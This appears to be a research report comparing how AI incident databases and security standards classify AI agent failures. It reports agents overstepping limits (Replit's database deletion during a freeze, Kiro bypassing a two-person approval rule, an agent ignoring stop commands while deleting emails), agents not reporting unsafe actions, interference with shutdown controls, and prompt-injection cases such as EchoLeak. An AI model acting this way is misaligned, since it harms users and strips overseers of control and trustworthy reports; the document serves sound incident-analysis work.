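The OECD defines a *serious incident* as one that involves death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. It sets no numerical threshold and leaves each jurisdiction to decide what is serious. A *hazard* is a situation, or one or more events, from which an incident could plausibly follow.

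Perset and Aranda place near misses among hazards. An agent's blocked attempt to delete a database would thus be an incident in AIID but a hazard in the OECD's classification. They also note that incidents can arise from the interaction of several systems, "including agentic AI systems", but they add no separate category for agents. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as an incident, since they include an organisation's financial and reputational losses in harm to property.

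A year later, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) set out what a report should contain. It selected 29 criteria from 88 candidates in four existing resources, including AIID. Ten of the 29 had appeared in at least three of the resources, and the other 19 filled gaps. The criteria fall into eight groups: incident metadata (nine), harm details (four), people and planet (three), economic context (four), data and input (one), AI model (three), task and output (two) and other information (three).

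Seven criteria are mandatory:

1. title;
2. description;
3. how the AI system relates to the incident;
4. information about the submitter;
5. supporting material;
6. severity, from hazard to disaster;
7. type of harm.

A report can therefore be complete without the date, the system's name or the organisation that developed it. A short mandatory list makes sense because the framework is meant for anyone, including members of the public who may not have these details. Perset and colleagues suggest that other bodies could make more criteria mandatory. For an agent event, however, most of what an engineer would need is optional, including the model's version, its level of autonomy, interaction between several AI systems and the steps to reproduce the event.

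Under the mandatory criterion on the AI's relation to the incident, submitters can select one or more of six links. The system may have been the direct cause, a contributing factor, or at fault for failing to act. The indirect links are overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. Selecting several suits the Replit case, where the agent's command could be the direct cause and the shared database could count as human error, which includes incorrect configuration. But the framework describes a direct cause as "a malfunction or erroneous output", and neither phrase fits an agent that competently does something its user had forbidden.

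The framework has four levels of autonomy, from human support to a human out of the loop. It classifies a system by its *maximum* autonomy, whereas CSET records autonomy at the time of the incident, so the two values can differ for the same event and both be correct. For example, if a user had set an agent to request approval for every command, its maximum level would still be high.

### A monitor that reads the news

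For now, the OECD's monitor gets its events from news articles and does not depend on people filling in that form. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that starts with Event Registry, a service that handles over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles about an incident read like accounts of a hazard, the event is labeled a hazard. Another model writes the summary and fills in the fields from three articles, which the system selects partly by the ranking of their outlets.

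Explanations of agent incidents often change, and new accounts can appear months later, as they did for the Hugging Face break-in in July, August and November. But the models write the summary when an event enters the monitor, and the system adds further articles for only four days. The OECD warns that articles arriving after that are likely to become separate events, although a later step tries to group similar ones. This timing may explain why the OECD's Replit entry still mentions permanent data loss although Lemkin soon recovered the data.

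The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a large total because it includes much more than specific failures. The total was about 17,048 when the newest entries dated from mid-September 2026, and it rose by about 34 a day over the next two months. One of the September entries was a study of agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulated environment. In mid-November, the hazards listed included a US Federal Reserve survey of financial risks and India's funding of an intelligence satellite network. These entries fit a definition based on plausible harm, but the total can't be used as a count of things that went wrong.

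Each entry has fields for AI principles, industry, affected parties, type of harm and the system's task, and some also have an autonomy level. Eight of the 16 newest entries in that November list had no autonomy level. One of these eight was about a lawsuit over AI systems that had carried out cyberattacks, and its task was listed as "content generation". An entry about experts' warnings of future superintelligence was labelled high autonomy, so filtering the list for highly autonomous systems would return that entry but omit the one about the lawsuit.

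### The MIT tracker and the intent code

The MIT tracker takes all its incidents from AIID and runs the reports through a language-model pipeline, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the process. A model first summarises the incident, lists the harms and assigns the risk codes. It then rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The pipeline also assigns a risk level under the EU's AI Act and stores a short justification for each decision so that a person can trace mistakes.

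Three of the codes concern cause. *Entity* is the main cause of the risk, coded as AI, human or other. *Intent* is coded as intentional, unintentional or other, and *timing* as before deployment, after deployment or other. MIT researchers designed these codes to sort descriptions of risks in published literature, and the tracker applies them to events.

The AI Incident Database publishes the definitions along with codes for 988 incidents. Intent depends on whether the risk "is presented" as an "expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". This is clear enough to apply to a fraudster who makes a deepfake, but harder to apply to an agent that breaks an instruction while doing its assigned task.

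Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space but tells it not to touch the photo folder. The agent writes in its reasoning that the photo folder is the largest and that deleting it would free enough space, then deletes it. One coder chooses *intentional* because the agent was pursuing a goal and expected the deletion. Another chooses *unintentional* because the goal was the user's and the user expected to keep the photos. A third might choose *other* because the agent's reasoning predicts the deletion but doesn't show whether the agent also expected the photos to be lost.

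All three coders followed the definition, which does not specify whose goal or expectation counts, or whether the outcome is the action or the harm. They agree on every fact in the trace, so more evidence would not settle their disagreement. A rule would help, such as one requiring separate codes for what the user intended, what the developer intended, and what the agent's records show about the expected result.

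A coder who takes the words "is presented as" literally has to follow the report's account, so the code would partly measure how journalists write. *Intentional* looks right if a journalist writes that the agent ignored its orders, and *unintentional* looks right if the journalist writes that a command removed the wrong folder.

This problem occurs in the published data. Of the 988 incidents, 416 are coded as intentional, but only 281 have a human as the main cause and eight have "other". At least 127 incidents must therefore be coded as both *AI* and *intentional*, and the codes do not show whether the intention was the user's or the AI system's.

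A coder's view of intent can also affect which risk category they choose. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals, and 7.3 covers a lack of capability or robustness. The deleted photos incident could fit either. Subdomain 7.3 is the largest in the published counts, with 253 incidents, but some of these would move out of it if coders interpreted disobedient agents differently.

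The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of all incidents were intentional and that only 2% occurred before deployment. The systems involved were most often used to make deepfake videos, so the share of intentional incidents probably reflects people using AI to deceive others much more than it reflects agents. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify as before or after deployment because some of the agents ran on an unreleased model and others on a public one.

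### How far coders agree

There is little direct evidence on how well coders agree. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently coded the same ten AIID incidents. The update reports their agreement on two of the scales as a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalizes larger disagreements more. Kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm, conventionally called "fair", and 0.56 for EU risk level, called "moderate".

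The experts then resolved their disagreements, and the project compared eight language models with the consensus. Every model comfortably exceeded the human baseline on the causal codes. On the EU risk level, four of the eight at first did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human baseline on every scale.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the models had an easier target than the experts. The baseline is how often the two experts agreed with each other, while the models' score is how often they agreed with the consensus. If two people agree on 60% of cases and settle each of the others in favour of one of them, each will match the consensus 80% of the time on average. The researchers also tested the improved instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, though they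 plan to check future versions on separate cases. Ten incidents provide only ten ratings of intent, too few to show how people or models code an agent that disobeys.

Mylius had earlier seen signs of a similar problem with severity ratings, estimating from spot checks that the pipeline's rating differed from a person's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents.

Wang and colleagues obtained much higher agreement. Two of them independently coded 139 incidents and reached kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 on the failure modes and 0.95 on autonomy. Agreement was high partly because the coders had written the definitions themselves, revised them over more than sixteen rounds, and had only two levels of autonomy to choose from. The design of the categories probably helped too, because the team based each failure mode on observable evidence in the reports rather than on inferred intentions. With a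 category such as "acted beyond what the user had delegated", coders can agree about the deleted photos without deciding what the agent meant to do.

### What the schemas leave blank for agents

In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to production, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The four collections have places for Amazon's name, the date and the disruption, but no dedicated field for the inherited access or the missing approval, which another company would most need to know about to prevent a repeat. Registries made only for agents are meant to fill some of these gaps.

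No field in these schemas records which files, accounts or servers the agent could reach, or with whose credentials. The system's name and purpose are poor substitutes, because two customers can give the same product very different access.

Instructions in force at the time of an incident, such as Lemkin's freeze, would appear only in a free-text description. The OECD framework has an optional criterion for use of an AI system in an "unintended/wrongful way", but this covers how people use the system, not whether the system followed its instructions.

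The autonomy levels come closest to recording approval steps, but they describe only a general arrangement. "Human in the loop" does not establish that a person saw and approved the command that did the damage. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely document approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions consistently, so they settled for two levels of autonomy. New fields would therefore often be empty at first, but editors could at least see from the empty fields what to ask the company.

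*Reversibility.* Under the OECD's definition of a serious incident, only disruption of critical infrastructure has to be irreversible. The framework's optional criterion for remedial action records what somebody did but not whether it worked. Lemkin got his database back, but recovery largely failed when Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing a project's cache. The type of harm would be "economic/property" in both cases.

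## Classification schemes built for AI agents

Three recent schemes deal only with agents, although two of them define an agent broadly enough to include some chatbots and self-driving cars. The Agent Incident Registry classifies publicly disclosed events. A taxonomy from Carnegie Mellon University classifies the ways interactions between people and agents break down. A framework by researchers at Harvard University and the Centre for the Governance of AI classifies causes. Two coders using different schemes may therefore agree on every fact of an event but give it unrelated labels.

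### Roles, routes and outcomes in the Agent Incident Registry

To build the registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court documents and the press. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and froze the collection on 5 September 2026 at 487 records. Every record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it. The team set aside another 52 leads that did not meet this requirement.

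Each record has a permanent number, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the Replit deletion. Enkrypt AI, the company that runs the registry, compares these numbers on its *Agent Incident Registry* website to CVE identifiers, which let every security advisory refer to a software vulnerability by the same name. The company also calls the registry "verified". The admission rule doesn't justify that word because, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, a quotation shows only that a source made a claim.

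| Field | Value | Meaning | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Agent acted | The system took the consequential action | 380 | 124 |
| | AI as target | Somebody attacked or exposed the AI system | 69 | 29 |
| | Human acted on output | A person took the consequential action | 36 | 31 |
| | Elicitation only | A tester merely drew out a response | 2 | 0 |
| Disclosure class | In the wild | An observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
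| | Safety failure | No adversary supplied the trigger | 92 | 87 |
| | Responsible disclosure | Somebody reported a weakness in a released product | 199 | 2 |
| | Research demonstration | Researchers showed that a failure was possible | 86 | 3 |

The disclosure class describes how an event became public, and a separate field records realised harm. The counts show that the class usually indicates whether there was harm, with 28 exceptions. In one research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the computers of 16 people who had not consented, so the registry counts it as realised harm. With a single field, a coder would have had to omit either the research setting or the harm to those people.

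The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. It fits *in the wild* because it was an attack on a working company, but it also fits *safety failure* because no outsider triggered the agents' actions. The codebook limits *safety failure* to events without an adversary, so a coder first has to decide whether the agents themselves count as adversaries.

The registry also has four levels of autonomy, from assistant to fully autonomous. Coders choose the highest level of independence the agent showed in the incident, not the highest level its maker advertises. Replit's agent is *semi-autonomous* because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each, but did so within a task that Lemkin had delegated.

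### What the registry's percentages measure

Kumar and colleagues concentrate on the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Realised harm occurred in 81 of these (24%), including 34 of the 38 safety failures but only 2 of the 164 responsible disclosures. The contrast is similar across the full registry, where realised harm occurred in 87 of 92 safety failures and 2 of 199 responsible disclosures.

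These figures are not failure rates because the registry does not count runs in which nothing went wrong. An agent's unprompted mistake usually becomes public because somebody lost something, whereas a security researcher reports a weakness so that the vendor can fix it before it causes a loss.

The 24% also depends on who publishes. One independent security-research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realised harm. The share with realised harm rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources. The records also leave out incidents that nobody published. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a separate list, also relies mostly on public reports, and METR could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had kept to themselves or failed to notice.

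The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is far smaller. It had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, according to Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, including unauthorised deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. The registry's 487 records cover nearly the same years, so the difference in size must come from what the compilers looked for and what they included.

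A controlled experiment can supply the missing number of runs. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated a harmless error, such as a missing file or a web page that would not load, in each of 2,000 runs. In 1,297 runs (65%), the agent responded with at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity, such as scanning unrelated systems or bypassing an access restriction. This rate applies only to runs that meet these errors under these settings. Several of the agents had full access to files and commands, and in one scenario an agent that met a "permission denied" message could obtain administrator rights without a password. The rate is likely to differ for agents with less access.

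### Autonomy and the contested labels

Realised harm occurs in 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems, compared with 8% for assistants. This looks like evidence that more autonomy leads to more harm. The table below regroups the counts that Kumar and colleagues published for the 336 records. The first number in each pair is the count of records with realised harm.

| Autonomy in the event | All records | In the wild and safety failures | Disclosures and demonstrations |
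|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Most of the assistant records are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy. More than half of the fully autonomous records are attacks in the wild and safety failures, which usually involve harm even when the system is an assistant. The gap between 8% and 54% therefore comes largely from the mix of records. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix, the shares did not rise steadily with autonomy. They were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, from the least autonomous level to the most.

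This does not prove that autonomy is harmless. If agents that act alone cause more accidents, those accidents will enter the registry as safety failures, and holding the mix constant will remove part of the effect a reader wants to measure. The approval-gated group also has only two records from the field. A proper comparison would need similar systems running at different levels of autonomy and a count of their runs.

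The coders also marked 113 of the 487 causal-role labels as debatable. They had coded 65 of these records as *agent acted*, and the other 48 might belong in that category. Of all 380 records coded as *agent acted*, 33% involve realised harm. Without the debatable records, the share is 32%. Reassigning them to make the share as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27% to 42%. The debatable labels therefore don't change the overall picture, but a difference of a few percentage points between roles is too small to rely on.

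One curator assigned or settled the initial labels. A second person then checked every record but could see the existing labels. This check catches omissions and contradictions, but it can't show whether two people working separately would have chosen the same codes, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure. Nearly a quarter of the role labels were in doubt, so it would have been valuable to have a second person label even a small sample independently.

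Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. The employer therefore has an interest in what the registry collects and how it looks, because it gains when incidents seem numerous. The separate harm field works against that interest by showing that 303 of the 487 records involved no realised harm. The team planned a corrections process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running in September 2026.

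### Fields that public sources cannot fill

Unlike the general databases, the registry has fields for access and reversibility, but they are mostly empty. According to Enkrypt AI's website, the registry records what an agent "could touch", but tool access is unknown for all 487 records. For 390 records, the sources contain nothing about how the safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues could not analyse reversibility, the agent's authority or the size of financial losses because too few sources covered them.

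The registry marks these gaps as "unknown", so a later reader will not mistake missing information for proof that there was no safeguard.

Where the sources contain enough detail, the registry can be used to find gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases. In every case, an attacker hides an instruction in the text that a tool returns to the agent. None covers an agent that does damage without an attacker, as Replit's did, although the registry has 92 safety failures of that general kind. The comparison does not require a failure rate, because one documented type of accident that is missing from a test suite is enough to show a gap.

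### Twelve failures between people and agents

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon instead began by asking what a person could know, see, stop or undo when an agent failed. They gathered 950 candidate incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database and excluded 255. Of those excluded, 135 did not involve an agent as they defined it, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68, such as disputes over training data, did not concern a person's interaction with an agent. The taxonomy is based on the remaining 695 incidents.

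To test the screening, two of the researchers separately judged the same 50 candidates and reached a kappa of 0.85. This figure measures only their agreement on whether an incident belonged in the collection and, if not, why. The separate test on 139 incidents measured their agreement on the failure modes. Agreement was highest for *unclear agent role* and lowest for *accumulated behavioural drift*, perhaps because a coder can recognise drift only by comparing an agent's behaviour at different times.

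To derive the modes, the two researchers wrote a short description of what had broken down in each of 200 incidents, grouped similar descriptions and revised the groups with the rest of the team. They arranged the modes in three stages adapted from older guidelines for human-AI interaction. They also coded two levels of autonomy. At the low level, the user takes part in each contribution the system makes, while at the high level the agent leads and the user only delegates, approves or watches.

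| Stage | Failure mode | Definition | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | Users do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 |
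| | Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | The agent reaches further or does more than users understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop the action before it takes effect | 60 | 54 |
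| | Intervention or handoff failure | Somebody tries to stop the agent or hand over to a human, but this does not restore human control | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | Those affected cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain a remedy | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | Over repeated use, the agent's behaviour moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 56 | 13 |
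| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission that users gave for one purpose gradually extends to other activities | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to depend on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage themselves | 54 | 5 |

One incident can have several modes, and the 695 incidents have 1,142 labels in total, so the table's counts can't be read as shares of a whole. Like the registry's counts, they cover published incidents and don't measure how often each failure happens in use.

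The categories are most useful where they separate events that a news story would describe in the same way but that need different fixes. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after somebody phrased the request as routine administration. The firm needed an approval step, but nobody had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had gone. This is classed as *no timely intervention*. In another case, a director of alignment at Meta saw an agent start mass-deleting her Gmail inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the process, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. This is classed as *intervention or handoff failure*, because she had time to act but lacked a stop command that worked.

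All twelve modes occur at both levels of autonomy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more than its type. For example, *no effective repair* covers both a chatbot that kept repeating a false statement its developer had removed and an agent that took another gym member off a waitlist and could not put them back. However, the finding partly reflects how the researchers derived the modes, since about two-thirds of the incidents they used had low autonomy. They acknowledge this and add that most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so comparing the two levels also means comparing older and newer systems.

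*Boundary violation*, the largest category, is too broad for some purposes. In one case, Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. In another, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. My AI had access that the user did not know about, while Operator used its access for something the user had not requested. The category's definition does not specify whether the limit was an instruction, a technical permission or only the user's assumption. Replit's agent broke an explicit instruction to observe a code freeze, but Wang and colleagues use the case to illustrate *insufficient control* because the freeze had failed to constrain the agent.

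The taxonomy is of little use to an editor who collects near misses, because the screening removed cases without an actual failure or harm. Its focus on people also excludes failures that occur entirely among agents until they reach a person. Much of what happened on OpenAI's unsanctioned message board before the attack on Hugging Face would therefore have no label.

### Causes and the records that establish them

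Neither the registry's roles nor the twelve modes explain why an agent acted as it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three groups of causes and identifies the records an investigator needs for each. It borrows the idea of a chain of causes from human-factors methods, which accident investigators use in fields such as aviation.

*System factors* are choices in an agent's development that stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

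*Contextual factors* are specific to a particular use of an agent: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it. A customer-service agent might normally look up a customer's orders but give generic advice when the order system limits its requests. Excessive access is also a contextual factor. One user's agent could log in to his computer remotely and changed settings until the computer no longer worked.

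*Cognitive errors* are breakdowns in observing, understanding, making decisions or carrying out an action. They are closest to the harm, but Ezell and colleagues treat them as results of the other two groups. If a coding agent overlooks an existing part of a program and plans to build it again, an investigator should also check whether the scaffolding showed the agent the whole program.

| Cause | Records that help to establish it |
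|---|---|
| System | System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, histories of changes to the model and software |
| Contextual | User prompts, web pages and other outside information, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions, with times |

The model's reasoning, responses and actions also help establish the other two kinds of cause. To establish any of these causes, an investigator may need to rerun the event, which requires the exact version of the model and its settings. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not rerun the event.

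Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask. A report should include the exact versions, a description of the tools and what they let the agent do, and as much of the activity log as privacy allows. The company should keep the full log and the state of each tool before, during and after the event. It should also record how the agent obtained access, such as with the user's credentials, with the developer's, or through an account it created. That record would provide much of the information missing from the registry's empty access fields.

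This advice is less useful once the records of an incident have been deleted. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. If an incident is discovered after two months, there may be no records left to examine. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where harm is more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases.

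They apply the framework to EchoLeak, the email vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. From public information, they could establish that the scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious text (a system factor) and that an attacker could place it in a user's inbox (a contextual factor), but they could not determine which cognitive error had occurred. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden command from a trusted request, or it may have identified the command as malicious and complied anyway. Better marking of untrusted text might prevent the first error but would do little about the second.

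The groups overlap. A badly designed reward, the signal that guides training, could count as a fault in the system or as a poor definition of the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose whichever category best points to a remedy. This advice is sensible for a single investigation but less so for a database, where two editors with different remedies in mind would code the same cause differently. The framework has no published figure for how often people applying it agree.

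### Stating a "cognitive" error functionally

The list of cognitive errors includes "misinterpretation of user or developer intentions" and "forgets or gets distracted from goal(s)", phrases that ordinarily imply the agent has a mind. Ezell and colleagues state that they do not intend this implication, and define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour. A coder can apply that definition by replacing each phrase with a pattern they can check against the records.

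| Cognitive wording | Functional wording | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed to notice an error message | The message was in the model's input, and no later output or action took account of it | The message never reached the model |
| The agent misunderstood the request | The agent's written plan described a different task from the one in the user's prompt | The plan restated the request correctly |
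| The agent forgot its instruction | The agent complied up to a certain step and then stopped, with the instruction still in its input | The scaffolding had removed the instruction from the input |
| The agent did not monitor its own work | A tool returned an error, and the agent continued as if the step had succeeded | The tool returned no error |

This translation helps locate the fault. If the scaffolding removed an instruction, the model could not have followed it at that step, and the fault lies in the software around the model. Writing "the agent forgot" would hide where the fault lies and could lead engineers to retrain a model that had worked normally.

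Misunderstanding is harder to establish than a missing message. In the egg purchase, the user asked the agent to find cheap eggs, and it ordered and paid for some. If the agent had restated the task in its written reasoning as buying eggs, the functional version of "misunderstood the request" would apply. If it had restated the task as finding eggs and then ordered them, the error would have come at a later step. Without written reasoning, an investigator could report only that the action didn't match the request.

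Since an agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence, rerunning the task with a clearer request can help identify the cause. If the agent stops buying eggs when the user writes "list the prices and do not order", the ambiguity of the original request probably contributed. If it still places an order, a misunderstanding of the word "find" is a poor explanation.

Some entries on the list are hard to apply to AI agents. "Insufficient consideration of alternative courses of action" may leave no trace in a log. A model might write down only one plan, and the absence of others would not show whether it had considered them. A coder could instead write that the recorded reasoning contained no alternatives, a weaker statement that the log supports.

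The definition, like the MIT tracker's intent code, also leaves unclear whose intention counts. Ezell and colleagues describe a cognitive error as a failure to perform "the intended task". Their example is an agent that manipulates a user into buying a product instead of finding one that meets the user's needs. But a shop that deployed the agent to increase sales might have intended exactly that behaviour. A functional report should specify whose instruction the action departed from.

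### Using the three schemes in one report

The entries below illustrate how the schemes could supply separate fields for the deleted inbox case. They are based on Wang and colleagues' summary.

| Field | Scheme | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Registry | Agent acted |
| Disclosure class | Registry | Safety failure, unless an adversary supplied the trigger |
| Realised harm | Registry | Yes, more than 200 emails lost |
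| Interaction failure | Carnegie Mellon | Intervention or handoff failure; no effective repair |
| System cause | Ezell and colleagues | Unknown: did the software pass the stop commands to the model? |
| Contextual cause | Ezell and colleagues | Unknown: what had the user asked for, and what could the agent do in the mailbox? |
| Cognitive error | Ezell and colleagues | Unknown: if the commands reached the model, what did it output next? |

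An editor could fill in the first four rows within a day from the user's description of the incident. The last three require logs, and the answers might arrive months later or never. Those three rows therefore need their own dates and sources, as does the recorded purpose of the Hugging Face agents.

The registry has four levels of autonomy and the Carnegie Mellon taxonomy has two, so a choice between them is necessary. The four levels keep more information, including whether an agent needs approval for consequential steps or acts alone. The two-level scheme can classify both kinds of agent as high autonomy.

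Jha and colleagues flagged whether an agent had planned, attempted or executed each unsafe behaviour, and whether it had reported the behaviour to the user. In half of the cases with unsafe behaviour, the agent had not reported it. These flags would be a useful addition to the description of the action. A database could record a blocked deletion as attempted but not executed, and an undisclosed deletion as executed but not reported, without making any claim about whether the agent meant to deceive.

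The combined form still has no dedicated field for the kind of limit that the agent crossed. In the inbox case, the limit was a user's spoken or typed command, which no technical block enforced. The registry comes closest to recording this because it maps its records to a list of agent risks from the security organisation OWASP, but it would be better to have a field for whether an instruction, a technical permission or a law prohibited the action.

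## How cybersecurity standards record an agent's actions

If an AI agent deletes data or enters the wrong system, the company using it will probably ask its security team to write the report. Security teams were recording unauthorised access long before AI agents existed, and they can choose from several standards, each covering a different subject.

| Standard | What an entry describes | Example |
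|---|---|---|
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | One known vulnerability in a product | CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker run code through the agent software OpenClaw after a single click |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | A type of weakness that many products can share | "Use after free": a program goes on using memory it has already given up |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | The severity of a vulnerability | A number from 0 to 10 |
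| ATT&CK | A technique that an adversary uses against computer systems | Running malicious code inside a legitimate program |
| ATLAS | A technique that an adversary uses against AI systems | Poisoning the data a model learns from |
| VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) | An event, as actor, action, asset and affected attribute | A criminal (actor) uses a stolen password (action) on a mail server (asset) and reads private messages (confidentiality) |

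MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs CVE, CWE, ATT&CK and ATLAS. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains that a full CVE entry in the US National Vulnerability Database includes the CWE type, which gives the root cause, and a CVSS score. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a problem that somebody can exploit, with a negative effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Nobody exploited anything when Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, so a collection of CVEs would probably omit the event.

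For the same reason, a CVSS score is a poor measure of an incident's severity. Kumar and colleagues contrast the Replit deletion with the email weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A CVSS score for the Copilot weakness would rate how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much they could gain. The score would be the same no matter how many customers attackers had stolen from, and no thefts have been documented. The Replit deletion would have no CVSS score, so an editor who filled in a severity field from CVSS would leave it blank, although a customer lost live data for a day.

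ATT&CK and ATLAS cover only the actions of an adversary. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maps VERIS categories to ATT&CK techniques but leaves out the entire error category, because ATT&CK does not cover unintentional acts. Human insiders are also difficult to cover. MITRE, explaining a separate project on insider threats, writes that no comprehensive, data-based framework exists for them yet.

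These standards work well when a person directs the AI. For Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, Anthropic sorted the activity of 793 customers who had misused its models for hacking into ATT&CK techniques. The median customer sought help with about 15 techniques. Some had the model write code and others had it carry out the technique as an agent, but the customer was the adversary in each case.

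### The missing actor in VERIS

It is hard to say who the actor is when an agent misuses access it was legitimately given and no attacker is present. VERIS has the best chance of providing an answer because it describes whole events and also covers accidents. A suitable test is the cloud outage caused by Amazon's agent Kiro, which had inherited an engineer's access and bypassed the two-person approval rule.

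Two of the four parts are easy to fill in. The asset is the servers behind the cloud service, and the attribute is availability, which according to the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* covers interruption as well as deletion. The actor is harder. VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) makes this field mandatory and offers three types:

- *External* actors come from outside the organisation and its partners, and usually have no trust or privilege. Kiro had both.
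- *Internal* actors are employees, contractors, interns and other staff. Kiro had an insider's access but was not a member of staff.
- *Partners* are third parties in a business relationship with the organisation, such as suppliers. Amazon had built Kiro itself, so there was no third party.

The actor's category depends on who owns the agent and who the victim is. SaaStr was Replit's customer, so to SaaStr the agent belonged to a partner. Verizon counts a partner as the actor only if it initiated the incident, and Replit did so only if its agent's command counts as Replit's own act. OpenAI's agents were clearly external to Hugging Face. These distinctions help determine which company should respond, but they put similar behaviour in three different categories.

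An analyst could instead list a person as the actor, for example whoever let Kiro inherit the engineer's access. But under the VERIS rule on contributory errors, an employee whose configuration mistake leaves an application open to attack is not an actor if somebody else then breaks in. If the analyst counts Kiro as the "somebody else", the employee is left out of the actor field. The analyst would list the employee only if Kiro is treated as mere software, because there is then no other candidate.

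VERIS also accepts "unknown" when the analyst doesn't know which type of actor was involved. That would be misleading for Kiro, because Amazon knew which system had acted. It would be better to add "AI agent" to the varieties of internal actor, which already include end-users and system administrators, to add a matching label for partners' agents, and to record separately who gave the agent its access. Analysts could then count agent events without mistaking them for the acts of disloyal employees.

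### Error or misuse

The action field has seven categories, and VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines the three that matter most here:

- *Hacking* means intentionally getting at information without authorisation, or beyond it, by defeating a security mechanism.
- *Misuse* means using entrusted privileges in a way or for a purpose that nobody intended. It need not be malicious.
- *Error* means something done incorrectly or inadvertently, including a malfunction. It excludes anything done "intentionally or by default that later proves to be unwise".

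VERIS distinguishes misuse from hacking by whether the agent had been given its access or had obtained it illegitimately, and an analyst can usually tell which from a log. Kiro inherited its access, which points to misuse. But if software enforced the two-person rule and Kiro bypassed it, an analyst could also select hacking, since VERIS allows several actions per incident.

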